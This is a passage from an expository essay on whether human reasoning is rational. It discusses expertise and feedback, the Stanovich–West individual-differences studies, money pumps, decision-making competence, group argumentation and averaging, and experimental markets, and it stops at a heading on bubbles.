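Reyna explains the results by *fuzzy-trace theory*, which holds that people take in both the exact figures and their rough meaning, or gist, and mostly decide by the gist. When the disease problem is described in terms of lives saved, the gist is that the certain programme saves some people, while the gamble may save nobody. When it is described in terms of deaths, the gist is that some people will certainly die under the first programme, while perhaps nobody will under the gamble. According to the theory, experts rely on gist more than beginners do, and this usually helps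 them decide well.

The instructions told participants that every number was exact, so the "at least 200" reading cannot explain much. But the choices were imaginary and unlike those the participants make at work. List (2007), in *Field Experiments*, argues that for many experiments a realistic setting matters more than a representative sample of people. By that standard, the study tested professionals outside their usual setting, on a task in which they were beginners. It is therefore better evidence on whether professional training in numbers carries over to new problems than on how accountants do their accounts.

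Other comparisons of professionals with students have given mixed results. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reviews experiments on groups including professionals, the elderly, children and animals to find out which habits are general and which selection or experience can remove.

### What experience has to offer

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is quick, accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is late, missing or misleading. Gary Klein, who studies fire commanders and other experts, had expected to disagree with Kahneman, but in 2009 the two reached much the same conclusion as Hogarth. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

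Weather forecasters find out whether their judgements were right more reliably than doctors do. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that when Chicago's forecasters put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, it rained about 30 per cent of the time. They made forecasts daily and learned the outcome the next day. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead studied doctors at a walk-in clinic. Among the patients whom the doctors thought nearly 90 per cent likely to have pneumonia, only about one in five had it. A patient treated for pneumonia usually gets better even if the illness was only a cough, so the recovery does not show the doctor that the diagnosis was wrong.

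Feedback on outcomes may not be enough to reveal an error. A golfer knows within seconds whether a putt has dropped, but to notice that he does two percentage points worse when putting for birdie, he would have to compare his success rates over many putts of equal difficulty. If he holes about half of them, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.5 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of putts of each kind. He needs 5,000 putts of each kind for a gap of 0.02 to be twice the standard error. Pope and Schweitzer's data contain about 6,000 putts per player over six seasons, and many of those were so short that nobody misses them. By contrast, a kicker who becomes predictable faces opponents who study his habits and exploit them.

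| Decision | What people find out afterwards | Error among the experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping cards | What the object fetches, often the same day | Nearly gone |
| Taking penalties | The result at once, from opponents who look for habits | Very small |
| Forecasting rain | The result next day, every day | Very small |
| Putting | The result at once, but nothing about the effect of par | About 2 points |
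| Calling strikes | Whether the call was right, but nothing about the effect of the last call | About 1.5 points |
| Granting asylum | Seldom anything | Up to 3.3 points |
| Approving loans | Nothing about the applicants they refuse | About 8 points, without rewards for accuracy |
| Answering framing problems | Nothing, since people rarely meet both versions | As large as among students |

The figures measure different things, so only their rough order is meaningful. That order fits the idea that people stop making an error when their surroundings reveal it to them, though it would be stronger evidence if somebody had predicted it. Another possible explanation for the putts and the strikes is that the remaining errors are too small to be worth correcting, and we can't tell from the table which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by telling half the players on a tour about their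 own gap between par and birdie putts. If the gap closed only for those players, missing information was the cause.

The explanation also limits what defenders of human reasoning can claim. They say that ordinary life gives people practice, but the practice is mostly in small, repeated choices. Someone who picks the wrong pension at 30, by contrast, may not find out until 65. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1986 that many important decisions are made once, that their results come late and have several causes, and that people seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise.

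### Problems without a context

Another reply to Levitt and List is that laboratory problems are not so unlike life. The Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich accepts that people do well to fill in a problem with what they know about the world and about the speaker. But he thinks they do this too automatically, and that people in modern societies often face problems in which they have to stop. Jurors must ignore remarks that the judge has struck out, patients have to understand percentages that describe thousands of strangers, and people signing a contract have to read the small print literally, whatever a friendly speaker would have meant by it. In Stanovich's view, someone who reads the Linda problem as a conversation is using a habit that will cost them money when they apply it to an insurance policy.

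For example, a lender offers £1,000 for a year at "10 per cent", to be repaid in twelve monthly instalments of £91.67. The true annual rate is about 19.5 per cent, rather than the familiar reading of 10 per cent, because the borrower owes the full £1,000 only for the first month and on average owes little more than half of it.

Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor found a costlier example in a 2017 study of the health insurance choices of 23,894 employees at a large American company. Some plans were worse than others at any level of medical spending. One might charge $500 more in premiums to reduce the *deductible*, the amount patients pay before the insurance starts, by $250. Most employees chose a plan of this kind, spending about 24 per cent of their premiums unnecessarily, and most did not switch to a cheaper one the next year. This was a small world in Savage's sense,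 since nobody had to predict their own health to see which plan was worse. The employees also had real money at stake, time to think and colleagues to ask, which makes the study some of the strongest evidence for step 6.

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West agree with Gigerenzer that reasoning should help people reach their goals, and they do not base their case on logic for its own sake. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, quotes their statement that "adaptive decision making is the quintessence of rationality". Like Gigerenzer, Polonioli judges people by their goals, but argues that people often fail by that measure as well.

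Gigerenzer, by contrast, would first blame the writer when people misread a medical statistic. In 1995 the British authorities warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of blood clots. The increase was from about one woman in 7,000 to two. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers estimated that the scare led to 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year. A warning that gave the two numbers would have been as accurate and much less frightening. Better presentation helps professionals too. Gigerenzer gave 160 gynaecologists a version of the breast cancer problem with four possible answers, and 21 per cent chose the right one. After a short training session in turning percentages into natural frequencies, 87 per cent did.

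This is sound practical advice, because rewriting one leaflet is cheaper than teaching statistics to everyone who will read it. But it partly supports Stanovich, because the leaflets would not need rewriting if people were coping well with the ones they get. Gigerenzer's evidence supports the view that people are able to reason well, at step 5, but also that they often go wrong in ordinary life, at step 6.

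His remedy also depends on whoever presents the figures wanting the reader to understand them. Health services usually do. A lender who can advertise 10 per cent has no reason to print the annual rate of 19.5 per cent, and in many countries lenders do so only because the law requires it. Stanovich calls surroundings hostile when other people arrange them to exploit a habit of thought. A borrower in that position can wait for a regulator to act or learn to ask what the advertised figure leaves out.

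## Whether people who make these errors fare worse

If the laboratory errors are real defects of reasoning, people who make them often should also do worse at other tasks that require reasoning, and perhaps in life. A borrower who misreads an advertised rate of 10 per cent pays for the mistake every month, but it is less obvious what anyone loses by putting the two descriptions of Linda in the wrong order.

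### Errors that go together

Most experimenters report what the typical participant did, but in the late 1990s Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied how participants differed. They gave the same American students several of the classic problems and checked whether those who did well on one also did well on the others and on the SAT, a university admissions test that correlates closely with general intelligence.

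One view is that errors are slips of performance by people whose competence is sound. If these slips are random, a mistake on one problem should not predict a mistake on another. For example, if 30 per cent of students slip on each of two problems, about 9 per cent should slip on both by chance.

In two studies, the correlations between people's performance on different reasoning tasks were mostly between 0.25 and 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing this work in *Informal Logic*, notes that in the first study every pair of tasks was related except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation.

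Ulrich Hoffrage objected that slips need not be independent, because a student who is tired or bored that afternoon will do badly on everything. This is a fair point about a single session, but it can't explain differences that last. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested young people on tasks of this kind at 19, at 30 or at both ages. Those who took both tests and did well on the first tended to do well on the second, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability. If some people were careless at both ages, their carelessness would be part of how they reason rather than a slip.

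### Ability and the textbook answer

Stanovich and West then considered the claims that researchers apply the wrong standard or that participants sensibly read the question differently than the researchers intended. They argued that if either claim is true, the most able students have no reason to favour the textbook answer. They took the idea from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who suggested that people who understand a sound principle better should be more willing to accept it.

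The table shows how closely students' SAT scores were related to giving the textbook answer. Where two figures appear, they come from two experiments, the first with about 180 students and the second with about 530.

| Task | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows when it is hard to believe ("whales walk") | 0.47, 0.41 |
| Wason's cards, with a rule that permits or requires nothing | 0.39 |
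| Trusting a large survey of car buyers over one friend's story | 0.35, 0.38 |
| Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.36, 0.37 |
| Judging from a table of results whether one thing affects another | 0.24 |
| Testing one possible cause at a time | 0.22 |
| Not judging a decision worse because a better outcome is easy to imagine | 0.21 |
| Judging a decision without regard to how it turned out | 0.17 |
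| Avoiding overconfidence | Negligible |
| Not assuming that others share one's opinions | None |
| Using the base rate in a medical test problem and the cab problem | Reversed |

When Stanovich and West added up the seven tasks in the second experiment, the total had a correlation of 0.55 with SAT scores.

The Linda problem followed the main pattern. Of 150 students, 121 ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", and they averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29. In the disease problem, when the same students answered both versions, most made the same choice twice, and they had higher scores than those who switched.

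Ability mattered less when a problem was easy. The 17 of 214 students who solved a card problem about travel destinations averaged 1,270 on the SAT, 83 points more than the rest. The gap was 36 points on the drinking-age rule and 9 points, which could easily be chance, on a rule that a manager must approve large sales. Stanovich and West explained this by two kinds of thinking, System 1 (fast, automatic and sensitive to context) and System 2 (slow, deliberate and able to set context aside). In their account, both lead to the same cards on the drinking rule, so it hardly matters which one a student relies on. On the abstract rule they lead to different cards, and students with higher SAT scores more often override the System 1 answer.

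### Whether able people's answers are right

The inference from "abler people tend to answer this way" to "this is the right answer" is weaker than it looks from the table. Among the students in the top quarter for ability, 56 per cent still committed the conjunction fallacy and 82 per cent failed the card problem that involved no permission. Stanovich and West's argument depends on abler students choosing the standard answer more often than less able students do, not on most of the abler students choosing it.

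Peter Ayton compared the method to an election with votes weighted by IQ, and said that science does not progress through elections. Jonathan Baron, who agrees with Stanovich and West about most of the standards, also thought that a standard has to be justified by argument, whoever endorses it. Another critic, Jerwen Jou, pointed out that the SAT uses tempting wrong answers to catch unreflective students. A student who has learned to read exam questions literally will do well on both the SAT and the reasoning experiments, whether or not literal reading is the wisest habit elsewhere.

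One of the reversed results can be checked directly, because the right answer isn't in doubt. It comes from a version of the Harvard medical problem in which the disease is AIDS. The disease again affects one person in 1,000, and the right answer is about 2 per cent. Yet the students who answered above 90 per cent had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10 per cent. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the standard might not suit the problem, as philosophers had argued. But the person in the problem was chosen at random, so the base rate applies, and the students with the higher SAT scores were wrong.

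The scoring may partly explain this pattern. Stanovich and West counted any answer below 10 per cent as correct, including 0.1 per cent, which only repeats the base rate. Hoffrage raised the same difficulty about the cab problem, where Stanovich and West accepted anything from 30 to 70 per cent. A student who subtracted the witness's 20 per cent error rate from his 80 per cent success rate would have passed with 60. The wording also mattered, since the pattern partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed the term "false positive rate". So the ablest students' answers were a poor guide to the correct standard on the kind of problem where people most wanted guidance.

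The conjunction rule has a short proof, so the correct answer to the Linda problem doesn't depend on which answer abler students give. But the differences between students do weaken one defence of the majority, who break the rule. Critics such as Hertwig and Gigerenzer credit them with intelligent inferences about what the speaker means. If those inferences take skill, it is odd that students with higher SAT scores make them less often. A defender could reply that skill in conversation is separate from what the SAT measures, and Stanovich and West accept that it may be. Hertwig instead cited a study by Denise Davidson, in which 65 per cent of second graders but only 43 per cent of sixth graders respected the rule in problems like Linda. By Stanovich and West's reasoning, he said, the younger children would have to be the abler ones. That is a good objection to treating ability as the whole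 explanation. But older children know more stereotypes, so they are more tempted to break the rule. University students of the same age presumably share that temptation, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

Cognitive ability also protects people from bias only in some conditions. In 2008 Stanovich and West reported a series of studies in which most students saw only one version of each problem, as people do in ordinary life. Framing, anchoring, the conjunction effect and several other biases were about as strong among students with high SAT scores as among those with lower ones. Able students seem better at noticing a conflict when they see both versions, but no less prone to the first impression.

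Later researchers have mostly found moderate links between reasoning and intelligence. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the usual correlation at 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks in probability and scientific reasoning. Even at 0.35, intelligence is associated with only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, estimated the correlation at a little over 0.5 after combining several tests of each, which removes much of the random error in any one test. Stanovich and West had also found that some of the variation not associated with intelligence was systematic. Among students of equal ability, those who did well on one task still tended to do well on others, and so did those who said they were willing to consider evidence against their views. Limited mental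 capacity therefore can't account for all the errors.

### The money pump

The standard argument that inconsistency causes losses, and not just low scores on other tests, is the *money pump*. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome, and holds a ticket to Lisbon. A dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket to Paris for £10, and she agrees. She then pays another £10 to switch from Paris to Rome, and a third £10 to switch from Rome to Lisbon. She now has the ticket she started with and £30 less. If her preferences don't change, the dealer can repeat the trades.

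Preferences that never run in a circle are called *transitive*, and expected utility theory requires them. The money-pump argument shows that someone with circular preferences could lose money without limit. But this would happen only if she met a dealer who knew her preferences, paid for every exchange, and didn't notice that she was buying back options she had already traded away.

Circular choices can even be sensible. In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer worked out the best policy for an animal that has to find food in winter. The animal burns one unit of energy in each period and starves if its reserves reach zero. It can feed in three places.

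| Place | Chance of finding 2 units of energy | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

With middling reserves, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, because the same two places will still be available tomorrow. Place A supplies on average only what the animal burns. If the alternative is B, which is barely richer, the animal has to start building up its reserves early. If the alternative is C, it can feed safely at A and go to C when it runs low.

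No dealer could use a money pump on this animal, because it prefers A to C only while it can still get C. A defender of transitivity can say that "A with C in reserve" and "A with B in reserve" are different options, so the animal's preferences don't form a circle. The philosopher John Broome has pointed out that if we may always divide options more finely, no set of choices will ever count as inconsistent. To judge whether people are inconsistent, we therefore have to say which differences between options it is reasonable to care about, and the rules of consistency can't determine that.

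### A search for the losses

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that people lose by breaking the rules of coherence. They searched a large database for articles on money pumps and transitivity. None of the 107 they found contained a case of a person being repeatedly exploited through circular preferences.

In his 2024 memoir, Gigerenzer describes this figure as over 100 studies that reported violations of transitivity, with no evidence that these led to money pumps. The original article reports only that a keyword search returned 107 articles. It doesn't give the number that observed circular choices, or the number that tested whether a dealer could exploit them.

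Of the 1,036 articles in the search on preference reversals, only four measured what the reversals cost. In these experiments, a person may choose a safe gamble over a risky one, but price the safe one at $3 and the risky one at $5. She can then lose $2 in three steps. The experimenter sells her the risky gamble for $5, exchanges it for the safe one she prefers, and buys that back for $3.

People did lose money this way, but not for long. In a 2003 experiment by Todd Cherry and colleagues, reversals fell from a third of choices to half that after three rounds of such trading, and to under 5 per cent after nine. In a 1990 study by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, a group that the experimenters could exploit without limit went from 55 reversals to one after three trades. Joyce Berg and colleagues had found in 1985 that trading did not make reversals rarer but cut the average loss on each by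 39 per cent.

These are the best results for the view that incoherence does little harm, because the researchers looked for a loss and saw it shrink. But the conditions were ideal for learning, since the researchers repeated the same trick several times in a row and the participants could see that they were losing money. The employees who chose needlessly expensive health insurance chose only once a year, and nobody showed them what the other plan would have cost. Most of them made the same choice again, although it broke one of the least disputed rules of rational choice, which is never to take an option that is worse whatever happens. The study of these employees appeared in 2017, too late for the search to include it.

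Arkes and colleagues found no measured harm from breaking the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice in 11 articles on it, apart from some studies of negotiation that they traced separately. They also found none in 200 articles on the rule that adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others. They then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples. They received ten studies and thought only one worth a closer look, an experiment in which people placed imaginary bets that broke the conjunction rule.

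Tversky and Kahneman's bet on rolls of a die used real money, so the cost of the mistake is easy to work out. The shorter sequence appears somewhere in 20 rolls about 12.5 per cent of the time, and the longer one, which most of the students chose, about 8.1 per cent. With a prize of $25, the students who chose the longer sequence gave up about $1.10 each on average in a single choice, without a dealer leading them through a circle of trades.

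Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for losses does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to measure, or they may have looked for them, found nothing and not published. Only four articles in a thousand measure a loss, so the lack of evidence in the rest reflects researchers' habits and shows very little about whether the people they studied fared worse.

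Arkes and colleagues do cite two studies in which more coherent people did no better than others. Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates agreed with one another under Bayes' rule, and whether they agreed with the medical evidence. The two were unrelated, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In a 2011 study of more than 800 people, Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson found that those who broke the rules of expected utility theory and of consistency over time earned more on average than those who obeyed them. Someone who always takes a small sum now over a larger one later, for example, can be perfectly consistent and still earn little. Both results are good evidence that coherence alone doesn't make people successful, but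 they don't show that an accurate or successful person would gain nothing by removing an inconsistency.

### Evictions, debts and sunburn

The broadest evidence on the other side comes from a test of *decision-making competence* that Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published in 2007. They built it from laboratory tasks in which people have to resist framing, abandon a failing investment, judge risks consistently, know how sure they should be of an answer, estimate what others approve of, and follow a written rule for choosing between products. They gave the test to 360 people in Pittsburgh aged 18 to 88 and asked them about 41 bad outcomes in the previous ten years, from blisters after sunburn to bankruptcy. They counted only outcomes that could have happened to the person, so a missed flight counted only for someone who had booked one.

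People with higher scores reported fewer bad outcomes. The link remained when the researchers controlled for social class and cognitive ability test scores, so these factors do not fully explain it.

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff examined the same data one outcome at a time in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). Of the 41 outcomes, 33 were more common in the lower-scoring half of the sample than in the higher-scoring half. The average gap across all 41 was 7.5 percentage points. Two outcomes were clearly more common among the high scorers: getting lost while driving and owing more than $5,000 on a credit card. The difference in debt may only reflect banks lending more to high scorers.

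Most of the gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted for age and social class, but about three quarters of the outcomes were still more common among people with lower scores. Lower scores were most strongly linked to being evicted, leaving a job within a week, being suspended from school, getting five or more speeding tickets and losing a home to foreclosure. Age predicted bad outcomes better than the test did.

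Social class is the main worry because it had a correlation of about 0.5 with the test score and the researchers measured it only by which organisation had recruited each participant. Two people recruited by the same charity may have had very different amounts of money, so some of the apparent effect of poor decisions could still be an effect of poverty. For example, someone with no savings can be evicted despite reasoning faultlessly. The outcomes are also self-reported, and a few, such as divorce, may be the best decision available.

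The study that followed young people to the age of 30 has similar strengths and weaknesses. Parker and colleagues found that higher scores at 19 or 30 were associated with less delinquency, less cannabis use and later first sex, but also with better-off homes and neighbourhoods. Much of this behaviour came before the first test, so a disordered adolescence might have lowered scores at 19 just as easily as poor reasoning might have caused the disorder.

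None of these studies measures separately the errors that the money pump argument concerns. Only two of the six tasks, resisting framing and judging risks consistently, check whether a person's answers agree with one another. The researchers score the other four against an outside criterion. Arkes and colleagues similarly criticized an earlier study of this kind for not tying bad outcomes to violations of coherence in particular. We can't tell from a single total score whether someone who corrected only their framing effects would have fewer debts.

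An experiment could give better evidence of cause and effect. In 2012 Dan Jacobson and colleagues reported that history lessons built around decisions raised high-school students' scores on tests of decision-making. If a school gave such lessons to a random half of its pupils and asked all of them about their jobs and debts ten years later, a gap between the two groups would show that the skill itself affects how people fare.

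Polonioli objects that critics of the heuristics-and-biases programme have not shown that people usually reach their goals. Polonioli also points to research showing that people are bad at judging their own abilities, detecting lies and knowing what will make them happy. These failures would matter even to someone who did not care about the laws of probability.

The money pump may also have led both sides to look for the wrong kind of loss. In it, a dealer ruins someone by leading her through a circle of trades, but people soon refuse such trades. The losses researchers have measured come from choosing the worse of two options once, as the students did with the die, or every year without finding out that it was worse, as the employees did with their insurance.

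## Groups, markets and institutions

The employees who paid too much for health insurance chose individually. The arithmetic that shows their mistake takes a minute to explain, and many of them must have worked with someone who could do it. Nearly all the experiments on reasoning errors have also tested people alone. Human reasoning could still be rational as a whole if people correct one another, which they can do by arguing, pooling their estimates or trading.

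### Reasoning as a way of arguing

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that reasoning, by which they mean finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion, evolved mainly so that people could make arguments to each other and evaluate the ones they hear. Listeners gain from what other people tell them, but speakers may lie or be mistaken. A listener who believed everything would often be misled, and one who believed only trusted friends would miss a great deal. Arguments help both sides because a speaker can start from premises the listener already accepts and show that the conclusion follows, and the listener can check the steps without having to trust the speaker. On the older view, which Mercier and Sperber trace to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, reasoning exists to help a person thinking alone reach better beliefs and decisions.

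They compare reasoning to the human foot. People can walk and run, but the foot is better suited to walking, which is good evidence that walking is its main function. If reasoning evolved for argument, it should be better at some jobs than others. Someone who wants to convince others needs reasons for their own side, so people should look mainly for those, which would explain confirmation bias. They should be better at judging other people's arguments, because a listener who accepts bad ones is misled. They should reason best when they discuss a question with someone who disagrees.

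Some older experiments fit these predictions. When Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail at school, they seldom raised objections to their own explanations. But when she and her colleagues gave mock jurors a verdict different from their own, nearly all of them found arguments against it. In 1979 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students listen to arguments for a new final examination. Among students who would have to sit the examination, strong arguments were much more persuasive than weak ones.

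Bias toward one's own side can save effort. If two people disagree and each looks only for reasons on their own side, together they cover both sides, and neither has to do the whole search. This works only if they then listen to each other.

### Wason's cards in a group

David Moshman and Molly Geil reported the best-known group result in 1998. They gave American university students the abstract selection task, which uses letters and numbers. Of the students who worked alone, 9 per cent chose the right two cards, compared with about 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six students who discussed the task.

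Suppose each member of a group of five has a 9 per cent chance of finding the answer alone. If the group took a vote, a majority would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. If a member who had found the answer could always persuade the others, the group would succeed whenever it had at least one such member, which happens 1 − 0.91⁵ = 38 per cent of the time. Moshman and Geil's groups succeeded about twice as often, so some groups must have found the answer although no member had it at the start. Mercier and Sperber suggest that several members may each be partly right, and that discussion lets the group keep the right parts. For instance, one student might see that the 4 can't break the rule, and another that the 7 can.

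Groups might also do better because members defer to whoever seems cleverest, or because working together makes them try harder. Mercier and Sperber reply that transcripts show most members changing their minds only after somebody has convinced them. Intelligence is only moderately related to success on the card task, so deferring to the cleverest member would not help much. People usually work less hard in groups than alone, and paying them does little to improve their performance on the task.

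### One member with an argument

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether arguments change people's minds. They gave 42 students in Paris the three problems of Frederick's reflection test. After each problem, the students read another student's short argument for an answer. In 40 cases, a student who was wrong read an argument for the right answer, and in 18 of these the student switched to it. In 35 cases, a student who was right read an argument for a wrong answer, and nobody switched.

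A second experiment used a puzzle about marriage. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

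In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 65 of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle changed their minds after reading one short argument, while none of the 19 who had solved it did. The people most confident of the wrong answer gave it up about as often as the least confident. The researchers then altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, and it misled only one of the 26 people who had answered the new question correctly. The argument's wording had hardly changed, so people were following its logic.

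In a third experiment, students in Switzerland tried the marriage puzzle alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. The share who answered correctly rose from 22 to 63 per cent. Eleven groups had at least one member who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the correct answer. In five of them, one student persuaded companions who had all agreed on the wrong answer. Afterwards 39 per cent of the students solved two new puzzles of the same type by themselves, so fewer had learned the method than had accepted the answer.

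Confident people sometimes mislead others. In a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues point out that a person may guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question and have no argument for it. Lucky guesses probably explain some of these cases, but confidence is likely to matter more when nobody can give a clear proof.

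Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, had twelve classes in Lyon, with an average of 19 students, work on the marriage puzzle and the bat and the ball. In six classes, students could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while in the other six they could see their neighbours' answers but not talk. The right answers spread through the classes that talked, as newly convinced students convinced others, but spread little or not at all through the silent classes.

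These results help to explain why large bonuses did so little for the students in Nairobi. The students lacked a good way of looking at the problem, which another person can often supply in a sentence or two. The results also weaken step 5 of the argument for irrationality, because someone who can tell a good argument from a bad one has much of the ability to reason, even if they seldom find the good argument alone.

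### Questions without a proof

In all these puzzles, one person can prove the answer to another. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, made the answers harder to settle by including a heated subject. Students in Argentina judged whether conclusions followed logically from their premises, first alone and then in groups. Group discussion raised accuracy from 71 to 78 per cent for arguments about ordinary facts, and from 67 to 77 per cent for arguments about abortion.

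However, when only one member was right, that member often failed to persuade the rest. These groups answered correctly 27 per cent of the time on the factual arguments, and 7 times out of 17 on those about abortion. Massolo and Traversi conclude that one correct member was usually enough on factual questions, whereas the majority tended to prevail on abortion. Their figures for lone correct members don't show such a clear contrast. Each question had only two possible answers, so many of these members may have guessed correctly.

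About 92 per cent of the students supported abortion rights, yet groups did worse than individuals on invalid arguments against abortion, with 65 per cent correct instead of 77. This is odd, because students with that view should have been glad to reject these arguments. Discussion can make a group worse at some questions while improving its overall score.

Borg objects to a different part of the theory, Mercier and Sperber's view that people's preference for their own side is a fault in a person thinking alone but useful in a group. She argues that holding on to a belief can be sensible for the individual too, since people usually have some grounds for what they believe, and revising it takes effort. Someone who has decided to buy a Honda can reasonably skip Toyota advertisements. (Mathematical models of individual confirmation bias support a similar conclusion.) She admits that holding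 on to a belief at some point becomes a refusal to face facts, but thinks researchers have to show in each case that a person has reached that point.

She is right that a one-sided search for evidence doesn't by itself prove irrationality. But the effort of revising a belief can't excuse everyone in Paris who kept a wrong answer. It takes a few seconds to check that a ball at five cents and a bat at $1.05 cost $1.10 together, yet in more than half the cases students kept their answer after reading an argument of this kind. The students who did change their minds, however, support her general position, because each of them had to judge the argument for themselves, and a group gains from discussion only if its members can tell good arguments from bad.

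Mercier and Sperber's claim that reasoning evolved for arguing is more doubtful than the experimental results. People read well, though nobody thinks that reading evolved by natural selection. Reasoning might similarly have evolved for planning and turned out to be useful in arguments, or the reverse. Researchers also knew about confirmation bias and the success of groups before Mercier and Sperber proposed their explanation, so its fit with these facts supports it less than a successful new prediction would. Discussion improves people's answers whatever the origin of reasoning.

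### Averaging

People can also help one another without talking. In 1907 Francis Galton examined 787 tickets from a competition at a livestock fair, where visitors had guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the actual weight was 1,198.

Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets, and five people guess 70, 90, 95, 115 and 130. They miss by 18 on average, but their average guess is exactly 100 because the low guesses offset the high ones. Now suppose the shape of the jar makes everybody guess 20 lower. The guesses become 50, 70, 75, 95 and 110, which average 80, and asking more people would not correct this shared error.

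If *n* people guess independently, the expected squared error of their average guess is *b*² + σ²/*n*, where *b* is the bias they share and σ is the spread of their individual errors. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of that figure, when σ is 20.

| Number of people | No shared bias | Shared bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 20.4 |
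| 100 | 2 | 20.1 |

An organiser can sometimes stop people from sharing a bias. A committee whose members had all seen a low number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune would end up with low estimates, but if half had seen a high number, the two effects would partly cancel out.

When people in a group make the same error, argument can correct it, but averaging their answers can't. Nearly all the researchers whom Miller and Sanjurjo asked about coin flips gave the same wrong answer, but most experts who studied the argument for the right answer accepted it.

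### Markets whose traders reason badly

Unlike members of a discussion group, traders each want to do well at the others' expense. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), replaced group discussion of Wason's cards with competitive auctions. People learned as much from the auctions as from face-to-face discussion, and they could apply some of what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to feedback about gains and losses and to the pooling of information.

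The economist Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics with Kahneman, began running experimental markets in the 1950s. He gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Buyers and sellers then called out bids and offers. Nobody knew what was on the other cards, yet within a few rounds prices settled near the level at which supply equalled demand, and the traders made nearly all the possible gains. Smith concluded that a market can produce rational results even if no trader could work them out. He called this ecological rationality, a term he applied to institutions and the customs that grow up around them, whereas Gigerenzer applies it mainly to a person's rules of thumb. When psychologists and behavioural economists collected evidence of irrational choices in the 1980s, Smith answered,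 as Ortmann and Spiliopoulos recall, that experimental economics was collecting evidence on the other side.

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people who choose at random can still behave sensibly as a group. Suppose shoppers have £12 each and spend a random share of it on apples. On average they spend £6, which buys six apples at £1 each but only three at £2. Demand falls when the price rises, as economists expect, although no shopper has thought about the price.

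Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder applied this idea to Smith's markets in 1993. They replaced the traders with computer programs that made random bids and offers and could not learn or remember anything. One version had a single rule, never to buy a good for more than its value to the buyer or sell it for less than its cost to the seller. In five different markets, programs with this rule achieved 97 per cent or more of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Programs without it achieved much less, and in one market only about half.

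An example shows why the rule has such a large effect. Suppose buyers bid any amount between zero and what the good is worth to them, and sellers ask any amount between their cost and £12, with every amount equally likely. The table gives the chance that a random bid is at least as high as a random asking price.

| Worth to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Gain if they trade | Chance of a trade |
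|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2 | £8 | 32% |
| £10 | £5 | £5 | 18% |
| £8 | £5 | £3 | 8% |
| £10 | £9 | £1 | 2% |
| £3 | £5 | None | 0% |

The pairs with the most to gain are the most likely to trade because a wider range of prices suits them both. The rule prevents harmful trades and makes trades with little benefit rare.

Gode and Sunder's programs matched people at getting goods to those who valued them most, but they were worse at finding the competitive price. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that when supply and demand are lopsided, the average price among such programs can be far from the competitive one, which human traders usually find. The rule also assumes that traders know what the good is worth to them. No bidding rule could have protected the employees who bought needlessly expensive insurance, because they didn't know this.

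### Bubbles

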